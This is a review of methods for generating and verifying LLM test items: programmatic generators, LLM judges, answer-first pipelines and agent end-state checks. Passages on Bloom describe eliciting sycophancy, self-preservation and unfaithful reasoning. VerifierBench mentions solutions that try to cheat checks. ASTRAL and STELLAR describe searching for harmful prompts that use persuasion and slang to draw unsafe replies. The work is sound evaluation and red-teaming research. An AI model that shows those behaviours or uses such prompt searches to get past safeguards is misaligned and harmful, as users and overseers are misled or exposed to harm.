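| L5 | 1,554 | 1,244 | 80% |

The filter also kept a smaller share of questions written to trip models up (81%) than of ordinary ones (92%). Generators may make more mistakes when they write hard questions, or the filter may reject sound questions because they are hard. Both are probably true to some extent.

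Zheng, Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation. The generators that had more questions filtered out also wrote questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well (a correlation of −0.62). But the correlation is based on six generators, too few to be conclusive.

Their human audit is also inconclusive. Two raters examined 150 questions, 25 from each of the six main generators, and both completed their labels for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of these, or 3.4%, and the uncertainty from the sample size alone runs from about 1.5% to 8%. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the 146, but they disagreed on four of the five flagged questions, so both found a fatal flaw in only one. They also rated the correctness of the reference answers on a five-point scale, where their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement).

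The filter removed 10.7% of all questions, about three times the share that the raters found fatally flawed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the filter also removed questions it could not score. Even so, it seems to have removed some sound questions along with the faulty ones.

Keeping only the questions on which ten models agree often discards the ones that matter most to a tester, because an eleventh model will get few of the remaining questions wrong.

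### Answers from running code and from tools

If the question is about code, a program can supply the answer. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages, built without human annotation. For each problem, the model DeepSeek-V3 turned a real piece of code into a self-contained solution and wrote test inputs for it. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) ran the solution on those inputs and recorded the outputs, which became the expected answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problem text last, so this is one of the methods that fix the answer before the question.

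The recorded outputs come from running the solution, so they are the right answers only if the problem text asks for exactly that behaviour. To check this, another model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each problem with its tests and discarded the pairs that didn't match. Six professional annotators then reviewed problems in six of the languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, ranging from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell.

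The most common fault was an incomplete description. The tests might call a function by a name that isn't in the description, or expect a particular sentence in reply to an unusual input when the description doesn't include that sentence. A model can then solve the problem as described and still fail the tests.

The 87.6% figure is probably too high because of how the audit was designed. The annotators saw DeepSeek-R1's own critique of each problem while they worked. They were told to assume that the problem text was correct and to accept tests that left out some edge cases. The figure therefore accounts for faults that cause false alarms far better than for weak tests that let wrong programs pass.

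Even so, 12.4% is a lot of invalid problems. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of the problems in the same six languages, so invalid ones could account for at most 22% of its failures. For a newer model that solved 80%, they could account for up to 62%.

Dropping every problem that no model can solve would remove many valid problems along with the invalid ones. More than 30 models were tested, and 33.1% of the problems in these languages were not solved by any of them. If 12.4% of all the problems are invalid, then at least 20.7% are valid and unsolved, so dropping the unsolved problems would remove at least five valid ones for every three invalid ones. Chou and colleagues also offer a smaller version of the benchmark that keeps only problems solved at least twice. It is better for telling models apart, as they intended, but it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

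*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of getting answers from tools to tasks other than code. The system looks for questions that a given model gets wrong. Its generator can run Python and search the web while it writes each question, and it uses these tools to work out or confirm the answer. It writes only questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the model's reply with this reference answer.

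Five annotators, four of them PhD students, each checked a sample of questions along with the evidence for the answers. They accepted 96.4% of the questions as unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers as correct. Some of the other 6.4% may also be correct, because annotators could reply "unsure". Their verdicts on whether a reply matched its reference always agreed with GPT-5.2's. This suggests the comparison is reliable, but a correct reply will still be marked as a failure if the reference is wrong.

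When GPT-5.2 was itself the model under test, it failed 29% of ProbeLLM's questions on average. If 6.4% of the references were wrong and each produced a failure, about 22% of those failures would be false alarms.

The share of wrong or unclear reference answers probably depends on the generator. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of Claude's questions and 56% of Llama's. Llama seems unlikely to be better than Claude at finding questions too hard for GPT-5.2. Wrong or unclear reference answers are a simpler explanation, but the audit scores don't distinguish between generators. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead take the results as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different generators.

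ProbeLLM's search may make wrong expected answers more common. It scores each question by how often the model fails the questions derived from it, and returns more often to questions with high scores. A topic where the generator keeps getting the answer wrong looks the same as one where the model is weak, so the search will generate more questions there.

The restriction to definite answers doesn't always hold either. One published example asks for a database design for a public library, with a justification, and the reference is only one of many good designs. The model's design had a real defect, because it stored the author in two places, but a sound design that differed from the reference would have been harder to grade fairly.

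### Judges with and without a reference

A judge can also grade an open-ended output directly, without a written expected answer. The judge then has to determine what a good answer would be.

LLM judges tend to be too generous when they have no reference answer. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that looks up policy documents to answer students' questions about deferrals. People and GPT-5.4 scored its replies from 0 to 2 on the same criteria. For groundedness, meaning whether a reply followed from the retrieved passages, which GPT-5.4 could see, the averages were close, at 1.63 for people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4. For correctness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and people averaged 1.24. They agreed poorly on the correctness of individual replies, with a weighted kappa of 0.14, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for groundedness was 0.40, so their scores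 for individual replies often differed there too, despite the similar averages.

Plausible reasoning seems to be part of the problem. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges gave too many points to students' flawed solutions when the approach looked sensible or the final answer was right. In two of the cases it describes, the judge named the student's key error but deducted too little for it, so more knowledge wouldn't have helped.

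Grading accuracy also depends on the judge. On 224 solutions written by an LLM, the root-mean-square grading error was about 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Consistency is not a good basis for choosing a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

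Giving the judge a reference answer reverses the problem. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers, and people graded the same answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Overall agreement was 88.3%, but the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers, often because they were less specific than the official one, and passed only 3% of the wrong ones. As a result, 28% of the failures it reported were false alarms. That share would rise to about 75% if the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a system that was right 95% of the time.

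A tester who wants to use a judge needs to know how often it misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, both measured on a sample that people have graded. A single agreement rate is a poor guide to how many reported failures are real, because it combines the two kinds of error and depends on how often the system was right in that sample.

### How Bloom checks its judge

Some tests measure how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters users who hold delusional beliefs, so there is no expected answer to write down. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that measures such behaviours. The tester describes the behaviour. One model expands the description, another invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and a third plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores each conversation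 from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations scoring 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues say they don't know how common any of these behaviours really is, so they can't compare the elicitation rate with a true value. Instead, they check the judge in three ways.

To check the judge against people, the developers scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 judge models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour has only three or four conversations, so a judge could misread one behaviour badly and still do well overall. The developers say they refined the judge's instructions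 by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, so the ranking may favour those models.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that added two points to every score would keep its correlation (apart from ties at the top of the scale) but would push many conversations over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed best with people in the low and high groups, and the researchers found no pattern in the few cases where one score was low and the other high.

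Another check tests whether Bloom can detect a known difference between models. The researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds with users, and hid these instructions from both the judge and the model playing the user. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction. It distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often.

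This is good evidence that the judge detects the intended behaviour, since a judge that scored at random could not have separated the pairs. But a model instructed to behave oddly probably does so much more obviously than one with a slight tendency of its own, so the check doesn't show that an elicitation rate of, say, 12% is closer to the truth than 6%. The result also depends on which model plays the user. For one of the odd behaviours, the two versions' scores differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points when other models did.

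The third check is repetition, with each judge scoring 50 conversations five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal, especially on self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. A tester can use this variation to decide how many verdicts to collect for each conversation.

### Human review

People are still the usual authority for all of these methods, but how many defects they find depends on how they check. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, reviewed programming tasks they had written themselves. A colleague who had not written the tasks tried to break each reference solution, looked for required behaviour missing from the description, and wrote wrong programs to see whether the tests would accept them. Of 138 tasks, 87 had at least one defect. In 59 the tests accepted a wrong program, in 28 they required behaviour that the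 description left out, and in seven the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

Those 28 tasks alone are 20% of the set, while AutoCodeBench's annotators rejected only 12.4% of its problems for any reason. This doesn't mean that people write worse problems than models do, because an expert who examines a task for as long as it takes will find more faults than an annotator who gives a yes or no with an LLM's opinion on the screen.

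Siddeeq and colleagues then regraded 1,890 stored programs with the corrected tests. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, although the gap between the best and worst models doubled. Since the old average was 91.0%, the old tests must have reported about 170 failures, so roughly half of those were false alarms. That is close to what the calculation above predicts for a system about as accurate as its reference answers. The true share for the old tasks may have been lower, because the models had written their programs from the corrected descriptions, while the old tests graded them against the faulty descriptions.

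A full review of this kind is too slow for thousands of generated questions. Reviewers can instead read only the reported failures. If the system is 95% accurate and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, they read about 95 of every 1,000 questions. This removes the false alarms, but it misses mistakes that the system shares with the generator, because those answers are marked as passes.

Reading a random sample of the passes as well can reveal these shared mistakes. In the earlier example, with 50 shared mistakes among 950 passes, reading 60 passes gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the reader must be able to recognise the mistake. Medical questions need a doctor, and even two doctors may disagree about the answer.

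## Fixing the answer first and writing the question around it

The methods in the previous section all start with a question and then look for its answer. A tester can also start from something with a known or checkable answer and write the text last. A teacher who wants a factoring exercise can multiply 89 by 97 and ask for the prime factors of 8,633 without factoring anything. Chou and colleagues similarly ran existing code to get the expected outputs and wrote the problem descriptions afterwards.

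### Programs that generate problems

The most direct version pairs a program that generates random problems with a program that checks solutions. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) contains more than 100 such pairs, covering algebra, graphs, logic and games. Each generator has settings for difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph), structure (which kinds of constraint apply) and style (variable names or how the problem is framed).

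Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generate problems for 44 tasks. One of them is the old puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none can capture another. A small item could come about like this:

1. The program picks a board size, here 4 × 4.
2. A constraint solver lists every valid placement. There are two. Going down the rows, the queens stand in columns 2, 4, 1, 3 or in columns 3, 1, 4, 2.
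3. A template turns the board size into a request to place four queens and give the column for each row.
4. The checker reads the columns from the system's answer and accepts either placement.

A single reference answer would fail a system that found a different valid placement. A 12 × 12 board has 14,200 valid placements of 12 queens, but the checker doesn't need a list of them. It can check whether any of the 66 pairs of queens share a row, column or diagonal. Checking a placement is much easier than finding one, and most of the methods below also rely on answers that are easier to check than to find.

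A test can raise a false alarm even when its answer is certain to be correct. Moving a tower of n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens per move, 8 disks need 3,060 tokens and 10 disks need 12,276, not counting any reasoning. A model that applies the method correctly but reaches its output limit would fail the test. Srivastava and colleagues therefore leave out problems whose shortest solution exceeds the model's output limit.

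They also say that every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so no training set could contain more than a tiny share. That count is weak evidence of variety. For the Tower of Hanoi they count more than 10¹⁸ problems, based on 3 to 12 disks, peg labels drawn from 26 characters, and random starting positions. Unless something else varies too, those ranges allow only about 10¹⁰ problems, and fewer than 800,000 if relabelling the pegs doesn't make a new puzzle. The queens task has nine different problems, one for each board size from 4 to 12, unless the program places some queens in advance. A system that knows the method will tend to solve every problem from one template, so a thousand of them resemble a thousand mutants of one seed.

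### Questions from facts and logical rules

A program can also derive new questions from stored facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, introduced this method for finding false statements by LLMs. They take facts from sources such as Wikipedia in the form of triples (subject, relation, object) and apply logical rules to them:

1. The database contains the triple "Haruki Murakami, influenced by, Richard Brautigan".
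2. A rule for inverse relations yields "Richard Brautigan, influenced, Haruki Murakami".
3. A template turns the new triple into "Is it true that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami?", with the expected answer "yes".
4. A second template with the opposite meaning gives a question with the expected answer "no".

Other rules cover negation, symmetric relations ("different from") and transitive ones (a person in Kyoto is in Japan). Chaining rules produces questions that no single page answers, such as whether Murakami and Bob Dylan have won any of the same awards. The six LLMs that Li and colleagues tested, all now more than two years old, gave false or badly reasoned answers in 24.7% to 59.8% of cases.

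The rules guarantee true conclusions only if the starting facts are true. Li and colleagues illustrate the negation rule with the "fact" that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but Bob Dylan won it, and they use the same claim elsewhere as an example of a false statement. Missing facts can also lead to wrong expected answers. The logic engine answers "no" to anything it can't derive, so it could wrongly deny that Murakami won an award missing from its list.

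The expected answer covers only part of the output. Li and colleagues also ask each model to list the facts behind its answer, then measure how many entities and relations these share with the stored facts. A model that answers correctly but cites unusual facts could fall below the threshold and count as a failure.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses logic to avoid the bad edits that invalidate many metamorphic tests. It starts from existing reasoning problems that come in both words and logical formulas. In one, the premises are that all social media applications have chat or video features and that TikTok is a social media application, and the conclusion is that TikTok has chat or video features. A program replaces "if A, then B" in the formula with the equivalent "not A, or B". An LLM then translates the formula back into words, so the first premise becomes that any application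 is not social media, or it has chat or video features. The conclusion still follows, so the system under test should give the same verdict.

Zhou and colleagues defined 20 such relations and tested them on 3,091 pairs of problems. The six models changed their verdicts in 20.8% to 29.4% of the pairs. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, especially for the two reasoning models, which didn't allow a temperature of zero.

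False alarms appear to be much rarer than with ordinary rewording. Zhou and colleagues examined 360 violations and attributed only five (about 1.4%) to faults in the test. In four, the translation had changed the meaning, and in one, a program had misread the output. The share was 38% in the study by Cho and colleagues, although the tasks and models differ. Zhou and colleagues' true share could be higher, because people checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 flagged in an initial screening.

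The method still misses mistakes that a model makes on both versions. With the default prompt, models gave the same wrong answer twice in 14% to 22% of the pairs. The rewriting also produces some problems that nobody would write. In one, the conclusion becomes that TikTok has chat features or video features, "or five times five equals one". The new conclusion is logically equivalent to the original, but a tester may not care how an application handles it.

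### A solution written before the question

Triples and formulas hold only knowledge that fits their format. A tester with ordinary documents can give the generator a passage and ask for a question that the passage answers, which suits applications that look things up in a company's manuals. However, in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that questions written directly from a textbook chapter were often only superficially related to it. They have the generator write the solution before the question.

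The generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first summarises the chapter's concepts and how they depend on each other. It then builds a solution trace, a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and each edge applies a concept from the chapter. A trace for a corporate finance chapter might look like this:

1. A payment of 1,210 in two years, discounted at 10% a year, is worth 1,000 today.
2. After subtracting a cost of 940, the project has a net present value of 60.
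3. A rival project has a net present value of 45, so the firm should choose this one, which is worth 15 more.

The generator now writes a question whose solution follows these steps. The question states the costs, payments and discount rate, and asks which project the firm should choose and by what margin. Wrong options can come from skipping a step, such as forgetting to discount, which gives a net value of 270 instead of 60.

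Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks whether each step of the trace is valid, whether the answer follows and whether the other options are wrong. This is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The generator tries to repair questions that fail, and the pipeline discards those that still fail after several attempts. Islam and colleagues used this pipeline to produce 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks for $515, or about 28 cents each.

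Checking the questions took far more effort. Two experts, one in machine learning and one in finance, solved a sample themselves before comparing their answers with the recorded ones. This took 118 hours, about 24 minutes per question. The sample included a random tenth of the questions, plus some that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, where mistakes in the answer key should be more common.

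| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong answers in the random sample | 95% range for the true share | Wrong answers among questions a strong model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 | 0.6–8.5% | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 | 0–4.5% | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 | 0–15% | 1 of 26 |

(The ranges are calculated from the counts.) These results are good, but not good enough to assume that every reported failure is real. The best model missed 28.3% of the machine-learning questions. If 3% of the answer key is wrong and the model lost marks on all of those questions, about 11% of its failures are false alarms.

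Islam and colleagues suggest that writing the solution first explains the low error rate, which is below the 5% and 6.5% that other researchers found in two popular human-made benchmarks. But they didn't audit questions from the same pipeline without the trace, so the strong models and repeated repairs may be part of the reason.

The questions are also spread evenly over the textbooks' topics, with an entropy of 96% to nearly 100% of the maximum, compared with 60–84% for existing benchmarks. This is mostly by design, since the pipeline works through the books chapter by chapter and the score uses those chapters as its categories. Still, it shows an advantage of starting from a source document, whose table of contents lists the topics to cover.

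### Agent tasks with a known end state

Applications that act on the world leave traces that a program can inspect. An airline's assistant that changes a booking also changes a database, so the tester can fix the final state of the database instead of an answer in words. Testers usually write a customer's story first and then work out which tool calls it requires. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, reverse this order:

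1. A sampler proposes a sequence of tool calls, for example to look up a customer, look up a booking, search for direct flights, change the booking and send a certificate.
2. An LLM invents a customer and a situation that would call for these steps, and writes instructions for a simulated user.
3. The LLM adds the necessary records to the database.
4. A program runs the tool calls. The resulting state of the database is the target.

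The agent under test then talks to the simulated user and passes if it leaves the database in that state, whatever route it took.

The sampler has to find sequences that are both varied and sensible. It chooses each tool t according to the two tools before it, c, with probability

P(t | c) ∝ [S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ]^T.

S⁺ measures how often t follows c in sequences that an LLM judged plausible, and S⁻ does the same for implausible ones. The weight λ sets how much the implausible examples count, and T how strongly the sampler favours high scores. If the LLM keeps rejecting sequences that modify a booking after cancelling it, S⁻ rises for that step and the sampler avoids it. After 3,000 rounds of training, the LLM judged 86.7% of the sampled sequences plausible, compared with 6.7% when a program picked tools uniformly at random. (The published shares are all multiples of a thirtieth, so the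 samples may have been small.)

These two percentages show another form of the trade-off between diversity and verifiability. Choosing tools at random is the easiest way to get variety, and any sequence that runs has an end state to check. But almost none of the random sequences do anything a customer would want.

Sampling also produced more variety than asking an LLM for sequences directly. Of 100 airline sequences from each, 68 of the sampler's were distinct, compared with 56 of GPT-6 Luna's. The share of unique tool combinations was 0.84 for the sampler and 0.49 for Luna. Keren and colleagues didn't check how plausible either set was, so some of the extra variety may be nonsense that a later step would have removed. The finished tasks had more than twice as many unique tool combinations as the hand-corrected benchmark the researchers set out to extend.

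A target state is of no use if nobody can reach it from the customer's instructions. To check this, Keren and colleagues have another agent attempt each task, giving it the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details missing. They tested the check on 136 older tasks, 17 of which were known to be faulty. It caught all eight faulty airline tasks and, as the published precision and recall imply, seven of the nine faulty retail tasks. It also rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail ones. If the rejected valid tasks were the harder ones, the check makes the test set easier.

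After this check, the pipeline makes the tasks harder by adding confusing database records and less cooperative users. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 72% of the original airline tasks and 34% of the new ones, with the same model playing the user. Most of that drop may come from the added difficulties rather than the more varied sequences, since the difficulties lowered success rates by 36–55% in a separate comparison of airline and retail tasks. Several outcomes may also satisfy a vaguer customer, but only one end state passes the test. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task for this reason after finding the customer a better deal.

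*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications. For each application, an LLM agent first writes a verifier that can read the application's files, settings and internal state. An LLM then proposes realistic goals without being told what the verifiers can check, so that the tasks don't favour whatever is easiest to check. The pipeline keeps goals whose outcome a verifier can inspect, extending the verifier if necessary, and creates the files for each task.

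For example, the task might be to add a new supplier's name and phone number to the next row of a contact list. The program creates the spreadsheet, and the verifier might check that the name is in the first column, the phone number is in the second and the older rows haven't changed. If the agent types both into one cell, the screenshot looks almost right but the verifier reports a failure. The verifiers' results matched human judgments on 113 of 120 completed tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge that looked at screenshots.

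In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements between the verifiers and an LLM evaluator to mistakes in the verifiers, and an automatic repair loop fixed 68 of them. The verifiers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The repair loop can't find a mistake that the verifier and the LLM evaluator share.

Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because a program couldn't fully check them. In a drawing application, for instance, a program may not be able to tell whether an arrow visibly connects two boxes. The 17 exclusions, few next to a thousand tasks, understate how many realistic tasks the method leaves out, because the pipeline had already selected goals whose outcomes a program could inspect.

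### Having an LLM write the generating program

People have to write each template, so most collections of generators are small, and all the problems from one template look alike. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, hand this work to an LLM. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight times for each of about 100 keywords, such as "path finding" or "time scheduling". Each time, the model wrote a small program that generates problems, puts them into words and checks the answers. One program works like this:

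1. It fills a square grid with random numbers from 1 to 9. The grid grows with the difficulty setting.
2. A template asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down.
3. The checker computes the lowest possible cost and compares it with the answer.

The published example has the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2. Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a total of 25. Going straight down the left side and then along the bottom gives 24, the lowest possible total. Here the checker has to solve the problem, but it does so exactly with a standard algorithm, while an LLM working in words may answer 25.

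An LLM judge then reviews each program and sends faulty ones back for one revision. He and colleagues also discard programs whose problems don't get harder as the difficulty setting rises, because such problems are often trivial or impossible. These steps left 418 programs, compared with 35 hand-written tasks in SynLogic, an earlier collection.

He et al. measured diversity by having an LLM describe 1,000 problems from each collection, grouping similar descriptions and computing the entropy. They report that their set scores 12.5 points higher. The published formula implies that these points are bits, but they can't be, because 1,000 problems can have an entropy of at most about 10 bits. Their set is plausibly more diverse, given the number of programs, but it's unclear by how much.

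The problems were built to train models, so the evidence on their quality is indirect. Training a small model on them raised its score on a reasoning benchmark from 65.9% to 75.2%. When an LLM worked out the reference answers without running code, the score reached only 68.8%. When the LLM wrote code to compute a reference answer, rather than code to check answers, the score was 74.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using code of either kind. The number of programs also mattered, but the score did not rise steadily with it. With the total number of problems held at about 16,000, the score was 75.2% with 400 programs, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25.

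The added variety is narrow because He and colleagues removed topics that don't suit rule-based checking. Nearly all the remaining keywords come from logic, algorithms and puzzles.

### How reliable LLM-written verifiers are

A pipeline like this is only as good as its verifiers. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 agent tasks and asked them to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. It then tested these verifiers on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions, including correct solutions in several forms, ordinary mistakes, and attempts to cheat the check.

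The main score, normalized balanced accuracy, is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid solutions rejected, minus 100. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, as does one that rejects everything, and a perfect one scores 100. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The table shows the top four and two others:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Normalized balanced accuracy |
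|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, which means false alarms for a tester. If GPT-6 Astra's verifiers graded a system that was right 90% of the time, about three-quarters of the failures they reported would be false.

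Yin and colleagues read some of the verifiers to find out why. In a banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the verifier rejected them all. In a retail task, a verifier recognised office items by keyword, but "headphones" was not on its list. The models had tested their verifiers, but often only on solutions that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption, or without a correct solution ever passing.

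Verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, caused 88–96% of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed. The methods in this section can catch all such verifiers, because a tester who fixes the answer first already has a correct solution to run them on. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68–75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. Going by the published shares, the remaining verifiers would wrongly reject about 3% of valid solutions.

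However, dropping a third of the tasks would also narrow the test set. On average across the models, verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions when they checked only the form and content of tool calls, 40% when they checked code changes, and 28% when they checked the state of an environment. So the filter would mostly remove tasks in which an agent changes something, unless the tester repaired their verifiers.

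Human-written verifiers need the same scrutiny. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checks were faulty. Thirty-five of those came from a single benchmark whose program counted skipped tests as passed.

### Whether diversity and verifiability must conflict

An edited request is easy to verify because it stays close to one the system has already handled, so the correct answer usually becomes less certain as text mutation moves further from the original. When the answer is fixed first, a solver, a logical rule or a target state can establish it however little the new text resembles an old one. Keren and colleagues' tasks are more varied than the benchmark they extend, and each still has an end state that a program can check.

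This works only if a program can reliably check a solution, which is often possible even when finding one is hard. The request must also determine which solutions count as correct.

Many requests to the in-car assistant meet both. The tester can first choose the conditions (Italian, rated at least 4, open now) and build a venue list in which the matches are known. An LLM can then write the request as a hurried courier or a chatty tourist would, in any language, because the verifier checks only the venue. The LLM may drop a condition, as it can in any paraphrase. To catch this, the tester can have a second model list the conditions in each request and discard requests where that list differs from the chosen conditions.

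The request about the in-laws who will only eat pasta doesn't meet the second condition, because "decent" doesn't correspond to a particular rating. The tester could replace the word with "rated at least 4", but then the test would no longer cover vague requests, which real drivers often make.

A tester who also controls the venue list can avoid some of this loss. Suppose the only places nearby are two Italian restaurants, rated 4.7 and 2.1, and a sushi bar. Any sensible reading of the request leads to the restaurant rated 4.7, so the request can stay vague and the answer is still checkable. But because the choice is obvious, the test shows only whether the assistant understood the request, not whether it chooses well between a quiet place rated 3.9 and a noisy one rated 4.1.

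For choices like that, a verifier can still check at least that the restaurant exists, is open and serves pasta. This catches an invented venue but not a poor recommendation. Zheng and colleagues point out that requirements such as being helpful or unbiased are hard to turn into exact checks. If the driver asks the assistant how to get through dinner with the in-laws, there is no venue to look up or end state to inspect, so the tester needs a judge or a person to grade the advice.

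## Searching for failures over a grid of input features

A tester who chooses the conditions first still has to decide which ones to try. The 13 features of a navigation request allow far too many combinations to run them all. The methods in this section use an algorithm to choose the combination and an LLM to turn it into a sentence.

### A test for every combination

The simplest algorithm tests every combination in the grid. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) does this to check whether LLMs refuse harmful requests. Its grid has 14 harmful topics, six writing styles (such as slang and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert), which makes 420 combinations. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each, 1,260 in total, and judged whether the replies were safe.

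The baseline was 1,260 prompts drawn at random from BeaverTails, a fixed public dataset, with 90 per topic. On five of the seven LLMs tested, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many unsafe replies as the baseline did. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found 22% and 31% more. The comparison somewhat favours ASTRAL, because its generator had 20 example prompts per topic that had already drawn an unsafe reply from GPT-3.5.

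Testing every combination becomes impractical as the grid grows. Eight features with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, which would take about 23 days to test at five seconds each. The 11,664,000 combinations for the navigation request would take nearly two years.

A common shortcut is to cover only combinations of a few features at a time. Pairwise testing includes every pair of values from two different features, such as "Italian" with "slang", in at least one test. For eight features with five values each, this takes at least 25 tests, and covering every combination of values from four features takes at least 625. ASTRAL supports such shortcuts, but they can miss failures that occur only with larger combinations. They also spend as much time on combinations that the system handles easily as on those where it tends to fail.

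### How STELLAR chooses the next request

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Their method is an evolutionary search, which keeps the combinations that did most harm and recombines them. For the restaurant request, it works like this:

1. The tester lists the features and their values. Content features include venue, cuisine and rating, style features include politeness and slang, and perturbations include filler words and missing words.
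2. The program turns each value into a number. Ratings have an order, so with the values 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 is in position 1 (counting from 0) and becomes 1/4 = 0.25. Venue types have no order, so "hospital", "bar" and "restaurant" simply become 0, 1 and 2.
3. The program draws 20 random combinations and removes values that don't belong together, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
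4. GPT-4o-mini writes a sentence of at most 12 words for each combination. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 became "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
5. The assistant answers, and the program scores both the venue and the spoken sentence.
6. The program draws small groups of combinations and picks the one with the worst scores from each group as a parent.
7. In crossover, two parents swap values. An Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 can become a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.
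8. In mutation, some values change at random, so the Italian restaurant might become a French bakery. Each feature has a 7% chance of changing, which is about one change per request.
9. The program discards near-duplicates, runs the new requests, keeps the most successful combinations and repeats from step 6 until time runs out.

Unlike text mutation, which changes an existing sentence, mutation here changes the list of features. The LLM then writes a new sentence, so the request for a French bakery need not share any wording with its parent.

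The search needs graded scores. If the assistant handles every request in the first round correctly, pass or fail verdicts don't show which requests came closest to causing a failure. With graded scores, the program can favor a request that scored 0.8 over one that scored 1 and base new requests on it. For the tests with harmful requests, Sorokin and colleagues therefore replaced ASTRAL's safe or unsafe verdict with a score between 0 and 1 during the search.

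### An archive of past failures

This kind of search tends to get stuck on one weakness. If slangy requests for Thai food often fail, the search selects them as parents, and soon most of the 20 combinations are variations on them. STELLAR-D, which Sorokin and colleagues presented in September 2026, makes two changes to prevent this.

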